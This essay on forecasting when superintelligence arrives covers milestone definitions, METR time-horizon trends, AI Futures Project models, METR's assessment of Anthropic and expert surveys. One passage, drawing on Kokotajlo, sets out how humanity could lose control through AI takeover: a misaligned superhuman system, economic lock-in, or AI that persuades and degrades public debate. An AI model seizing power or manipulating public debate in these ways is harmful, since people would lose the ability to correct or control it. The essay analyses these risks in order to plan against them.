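# How much time there is to prepare for superintelligence, and how to plan when the date is uncertain

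## Decide what is being timed

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and informed people disagree about whether they will succeed next year, in twenty years or much later. The preparations that governments and researchers might want to finish first are slow. Laws can take years to pass and treaties can take longer to negotiate, and nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control a system smarter than its makers.

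Asking how much time there is to prepare means comparing the time until superintelligence, or until some earlier event that closes off the options, with the time the preparations need. People in the field call a forecast of the time until superintelligence or the earlier event a timeline. A proper timeline names a milestone and spreads probability over a range of dates. In conversation people often just say "2030", which makes it hard to know what they have predicted.

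### How the question arose

In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, and wrote that human survival depends on building it early (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's forecast and added his own. Extrapolating from computer hardware, he expected greater-than-human intelligence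 within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years already, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared computer speeds with estimates of the brain's processing power and argued that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* was more guarded, in a line quoted by The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*: "We have little idea when the detonation will occur". In those years, people with "short timelines" saw a real chance of very advanced AI within ten or twenty years and wanted to start preparing because it might take decades. People with "long timelines" saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty years and thought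 preparing was a waste of effort. *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, observed that this distinction had largely collapsed. Company leaders and traditional sceptics now gave forecasts between about three and twenty years, so a long timeline had become roughly what a short one used to be. Toner was describing people who follow AI closely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* objected that a room full of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea of AI taking their jobs soon.

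### Names for the thresholds

Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they can't do some things that a person can. The scientific community, for example, can't hold a conversation.

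The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional scored 50 on a test and the best person alive scored 80, the AI would need 140. Few cognitive tasks have a scale that allows this calculation, so the definition is hard to apply exactly. Still, it implies that an AI that only matches the best human is well short of superintelligence.

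The same group tracks two earlier milestones. The first is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is defined by its ability at AI research only. Under the 2025 definition, a SAR can fully automate that research and make human researchers obsolete. It matches the best of them in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Under the definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has roughly reached a SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Read literally, the newer test is a little easier to pass, since people might still contribute something alongside the AIs. The second milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore automate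 all white-collar work.

The transition is the period between AI that largely automates AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. It would be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes an older and a current picture of this process. In the older one, a single program rewrites its own source code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can step in. In the current one, thousands of researchers work with AI systems that take over coding and simple experiments first, then perhaps more of the research. The current picture has no obvious starting moment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, concedes this but still finds it useful to speak of a point when the process has clearly begun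 in earnest, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner.

Ord's preferred threshold is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. *Broad Timelines*, Ord's early 2026 essay for Forethought, gives several rough markers for it: the AI could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These markers might be reached years apart. Ord chooses this threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to face severe disruption, whatever their purpose.

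All of these thresholds are vague, and some commentators conclude that terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) are useless. Ord disagrees, comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers who see the mountain from afar bring ropes for the stretch inside the cloud, where they will see little, and cameras for the view from above. The haze thickens and thins so gradually that they cannot say exactly when they entered or left the cloud, but they were still right to bring both. In the same way, the terms are most useful for planning well ahead and least useful near the thresholds themselves. Ord thinks we are already at the hazy edge of AGI, and a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems count as AGI. A loose threshold is therefore good enough for deciding whether to start a five-year research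 programme, but it would be a poor basis for a rule that takes effect on a particular day.

### Which event sets the deadline

"How long do we have?" can refer to several different events. Mowshowitz lists six, ending with the death of every human being. Four kinds of event matter most for a planner:

- A capability exists. Some laboratory has a system that can do a stated thing, perhaps before anyone outside knows.
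- AI research runs without people. Humans may still hold the titles, but the work no longer depends on them.
- The world visibly changes, in employment, economic growth, war or science.
- Human decisions stop mattering, because nothing people could still do would alter the outcome. This is the point of no return.

The gaps between them could be long. In the July 2026 interview, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, with more raw ability than anyone but no practical experience, relationships or trust. Some of that experience takes calendar time to acquire, because running more copies doesn't let the system experience a business cycle that hasn't happened yet. Ord puts the lag between superintelligence and senior-level competence at six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

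Two forecasters can therefore agree about what will happen and when, and still name different years. Suppose both expect a SAR in 2028, a TED-AI in 2029 and a transformed economy in 2036. Asked when "AGI" will arrive, one answers 2029 and the other 2036 because they define the term differently. Surveys show a similar effect. The AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another, and that the answers also shifted a great deal with the framing of the question. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the matter through, as well as that the two definitions differ.

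Forecasts also depend on assumptions. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who shares their view of the technology but expects governments to intervene should forecast a later year. Ord counts forecasting what could happen instead of what will happen among the most common mistakes in the field.

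For planning when to act, the fourth event is the best candidate for the deadline. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that the day that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which might be years before any AI governs anything. He gave three ways this could happen. A laboratory might have a superhuman system safely contained but not know how to align it, while rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Weaker systems might spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, even as safety research falls behind. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, but damage public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

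None of these would show up as a date on a capability chart, and Kokotajlo allowed that influence might be lost gradually over several years, perhaps starting in the past. The point of no return also depends on the measure being considered. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate has to be started at least five years before the deadline, while an emergency order that a government can issue in a week remains an option almost until the end. Each measure therefore has its own last useful starting date, and finding it requires a forecast of the deadline and an estimate of how long the measure takes.

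### Reading a forecast

Knowing that a technology is coming is different from knowing when. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about atomic weapons but could not have told it that the first would be ready for testing in six years, an example that If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* uses to make the point. An honest forecast in that position is a spread of probabilities. Here is an invented one, made at the end of 2026, for the arrival of a SAR:

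| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, but this forecaster gives only a 30% chance that a SAR will arrive by the end of that year. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2030. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045, leaving a 10% chance on either side. The distribution is skewed because an event can come much later than expected but only so much earlier, and the long right tail pulls the median past the mode.

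Published forecasts often cover a wide range of dates. In early 2026, Ord reproduced one of Kokotajlo's forecasts for TED-AI, with a mode of 2028, a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Later evidence has made that forecast out of date. Ord remarks that if someone shortened it to "four years", almost everybody would hear "between three and five".

Confusing the mode with the median has already led newspapers to misreport a forecast. A note now attached to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that 2027 was the group's mode, or most likely year, at publication and that its medians were somewhat later. When the group released new forecasts, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The group corrected them in *Clarifying how our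 AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its forecasts had moved later at that point, but by less than this comparison suggested.

### The basic test

Lead time is the time between now and the moment after which preparation no longer helps. Preparation time is how long a measure needs from the decision to take it until it works. As a first approximation, take the start of the transition as the deadline. Call the unknown time until then T, the measure's preparation time d, and its value if it is ready in time V. The measure helps only if T is greater than d, so

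expected value = V × P(T > d),

where P(T > d) is the probability that the transition starts later than d from now. Suppose that better security at an AI laboratory would take two years to install and would be worth 100 units if it were ready. In the table the chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 is 30%, which leaves 70%:

100 × 0.70 = 70.

The whole distribution matters here. A planner who used only the mode would expect the work to finish just as the SAR arrived and might give up on it, while one who used only the median would expect to have two years to spare and count the full 100.

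In the Forethought essay, Ord applies the same calculation to a real decision about whether to write a book. A book takes about five years from planning to having an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise have been.

The formula is crude in two ways. It treats a measure as worthless until it is finished and fully valuable afterwards, although a half-secured laboratory is probably better than an unsecured one. It also takes d as known, although large projects overrun. Both simplifications are easy to relax once there are figures to put in. A mistake about the deadline does more damage, because the planner can't detect it from the arithmetic. If the security work had to be finished a year before the SAR to be useful, say because thieves would want the model by then, the relevant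 figure would be the chance of no SAR by the end of 2029, which is 58%. The measure would then be worth 58 units instead of the 70 the planner had counted. Spending a year deciding whether to begin would reduce its value by the same 12 units.

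## Estimate the date from trends and models

To estimate a date from a trend, a forecaster picks a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily, decides what level a milestone requires, and works out when the trend will reach that level. For automated AI research, the best-known measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure to explain how models could beat experts on exams and still be little use for whole projects. Models from early 2025 almost always finished tasks that take people less than four minutes, but finished fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours.

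METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, t. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

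P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The odds of success also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR timed were as unfamiliar with each task as a new hire would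 be, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less work than someone who knows the project would do in a day.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. Growth has been faster since 2023, but how much faster depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one. Counting only from 2024, the figures were 109 and 89 days. Most of the models were the same in both versions, but the new suite lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Shifts like these were enough to steepen the trend.

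### From a trend to a date

If the best model's horizon is H₀, the milestone requires H*, and the horizon doubles every D days, then

waiting time = D × log₂(H* / H₀).

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Suppose, then, that the best model had a 16-hour horizon at the start of that month. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, so reaching it takes just under seven doublings. At 131 days each, that is 912 days, which leads to October 2028. Other choices give other dates:

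| Required horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | February 2027 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | October 2028 | January 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | May 2028 | May 2029 | December 2030 |

METR has published all three doubling times, each for a different period. Using the slowest instead of the fastest makes the date in the middle row two years later. Raising the required horizon from one working year to three adds five to ten months.

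The starting point is also uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That range spans about two doublings, or nine months at 131 days per doubling. The data is weakest for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it does. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour, so models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, and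 the trend since 2023 overstates how fast they improved. The easy stretch can't explain all of the speed, though, because Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Sonnet 3.7 with more than five times the horizon, a doubling about every 113 days on tasks well past that stretch.

A more serious doubt is that success on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of ability had accelerated since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more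 open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to work on next is a large part of research, and these two tasks test something closer to that skill than coding tasks do.

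### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model tracks effective compute instead of extrapolating a trend over calendar time. Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer would need to train an equally capable model using a fixed set of older methods. It equals the computing actually used multiplied by the "compute multipliers" from better algorithms. A training run with three times the computing and methods twice as efficient has six times the effective compute.

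The first milestone in the model is the automated coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an AC needs, then projects how fast effective compute will grow with more chips, more staff and better algorithms. As AI takes over coding, researchers can build and run experiments faster, so they find better algorithms sooner. Later systems also have better research taste, which speeds up progress further. A straight extrapolation leaves out this feedback. In August 2026 the group began to account for companies having to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms, which made the very fastest outcomes less likely.

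The hard part is estimating how much effective compute an AC needs. The group originally used the time horizon for this, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call its weaknesses huge. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling should take less time than the last, which greatly affects the forecast. If the horizon is 16 hours in May 2026 and every doubling takes 131 days, it reaches a working year in October 2028. If each doubling after the first instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches a working year in March 2028 and exceeds any finite length before the end of 2029.

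The August update therefore added two other anchors. The group's favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The waiting time is then

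5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The estimate of present uplift was a compromise between measurements that differ widely. In a trial with software developers, METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 averaged 4. Using 1.2 in the formula moves the date to May 2029, while using 4 moves it to September 2027.

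Surveys of this kind are weak evidence about the level of uplift. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, citing its own research on how poorly people answer such questions. Kokotajlo replies that a constant exaggeration wouldn't distort the trend. Anthropic's figure had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so unless staff were increasingly exaggerating, uplift was growing quickly, whatever its true level. Enthusiasm for a new tool could well grow over seven months, though, and Kokotajlo did use a slower growth rate than the survey implied.

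Revenue, the other new anchor, is at least counted rather than guessed, but its growth rate isn't stable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. Extending the trend means assuming that Anthropic can keep up that pace as the largest company in the group.

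All three anchors gave similar dates for an AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since all three follow the same few companies through the same period of rapid growth. The authors' overall forecasts, which assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, still differed widely:

| August 2026 forecast for an AC | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
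|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of how fast AI was improving inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. Forecasters had lacked such an estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study was done. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

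The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that METR's judgement applied to well-specified tasks.

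When METR pooled models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the scores were too low, some of the apparent speed-up comes only from the low starting point.

The result also depends on models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That explanation no longer fits when recent internal models are included.

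METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

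Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had reasons to word its findings carefully, since its reputation depends on its independence and its access depends on companies' goodwill. Its conclusion is therefore credible as expert testimony, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible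 that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How a doubled pace became a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project published a new forecast five days later. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI estimate gives about the same number. Even in his August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

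A 1.7-fold or twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Effective compute grows through more computing and better algorithms, and AI research speeds up only the algorithms. If better algorithms normally provide a share s of the growth, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double overall growth. That is three times as fast if s is one half, and two and a half times as fast if s is two thirds.

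Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

If the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour, tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which means four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The similarity is suggestive, but the tenfold figure depends on the square-root assumption. If experiments limit progress more than this assumes, the same progress would have needed even more labour, and further gains from automation would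 run out sooner.

Lifland and colleagues then dated the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in several ways:

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of improvement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated different research tasks | Late 2027 |
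| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each extra point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A runaway improvement in software, without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per index point, the later date comes from taking staff reports at face value, and the earlier one comes from assuming there was no meaningful automation a year before. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software can improve itself without more chips, and the group inferred the SAR date from that prediction.

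The filtered model runs many simulated futures with different assumptions and discards those that do not match METR's figure. Its date is the earliest because it includes the feedback from automation and most of the surviving futures already have AI with better research taste. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Filtering this way is sound if the model is basically right and only its settings were off. But an observation with less than a 4% chance under the model also suggests that the model itself may be wrong, in which case the surviving futures match the evidence for the wrong reasons. The group looked for an explanation and reached no strong conclusion.

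After weighing all this, all the authors thought a SAR likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The methods support each other less than the table suggests, because several use Anthropic's own data and the filtered model takes its speed-up directly from METR's report. If the pace at Anthropic is closer to the pooled figure of 1.4, several dates will move together.

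### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

Figures from inside OpenAI and Google give more reason for caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hoped to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

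In November OpenAI followed this with a more detailed report on its agents' uneven performance, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

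*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the extrapolations most directly. It compares the horizons implied by benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about real work inside the companies. For the best models at the start of September, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about twelve minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

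Part of that gap could arise because researchers sometimes give agents vague requests or problems that nobody could solve. If more than a fifth of the tasks are like that, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%, and its measured horizon would be close to zero. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals. Impossible tasks are a weaker explanation for the slow growth, unless researchers have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, as one would expect. Even allowing generously for these problems, a benchmark horizon of a day or more does not mean that a company can leave its agents to do a day of research unsupervised.

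Limits on computing power could also slow progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in both training compute and human staff to slow. They calculated that this would delay the run-up to superintelligence by almost a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the details needed to judge how strong that evidence is.

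### How far the estimates have moved

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check. In the February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, estimated that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

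The time horizon was moving at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the path the 2025 model implied at the scenario's speed, and at 66% when compared with the published curve, which contained an error.

At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's final stretch from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August the group put it between 70% and 90%. Although most measures were behind the scenario, METR's November figures implied that AI's effect on research, which drives the other measures, was five months ahead of it.

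The authors' own dates have moved as much. They had pushed their forecasts later during 2025, and then brought them forward three times in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

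A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to do far more than an automated coder (AC), so the last step, from AC to SAR, is larger than the dates suggest. In August, Kokotajlo had still given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

Some of these changes came from new measurements and some from judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's new tasks and three newly tested models as reasons for the April revision. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his from 5.5 to 4.5. Separately, Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one year. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

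Forecasts based on trends have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. They did not, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. A year later, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Within fifteen months, he had expected progress to be too fast and then, if METR is right, too slow. A planner who adopts the November dates should allow for the next revision to move them by a year or more in either direction.

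## Combine disagreeing forecasts into one distribution

Forecasting a date with a model still requires the modeller to judge which measurements matter and how to account for what the model leaves out, such as export controls and skills that no benchmark tests. Asking many informed people can help, because they can consider factors the models omit, and some of their errors cancel if they reason separately. But their answers differ by decades, and a planner has to combine them into one distribution.

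### What surveys and panels find

The newest large source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth round, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its participants included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the first round.

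The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert's central year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a central year of 2047.

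The experts' years apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The question is also about when the panel will agree that the capability exists, which could be well after it arrives. The Institute had trouble with a similar question in an earlier round, which offered three scenarios for 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that even the slowest scenario described fast progress. That question also asked people to predict the panel's eventual verdict, but the Institute reported their answers as the probabilities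 of the scenarios themselves. Comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that it later corrected this reporting.

Surveys of AI researchers have larger samples but are older. The best-known series covers people who publish at the top conferences. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when labour would be fully automated. The median answers were 2047 to the first question and 2116 to the second, 69 years apart. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

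Even the published medians depend partly on the analyst. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves, and both steps require judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also asks whether the earlier dates reflect real learning or the old habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. In 2023, the year 2047 was 24 years ahead, which is within that range.

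Metaculus, a site where anybody can submit a forecast and revise it at any time, reacts faster. Over five years, its average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five. The drawback of this open format is that the forecasters are self-selected.

### How good the forecasters have been

Recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they promised within six months generally arrived in six to eighteen.

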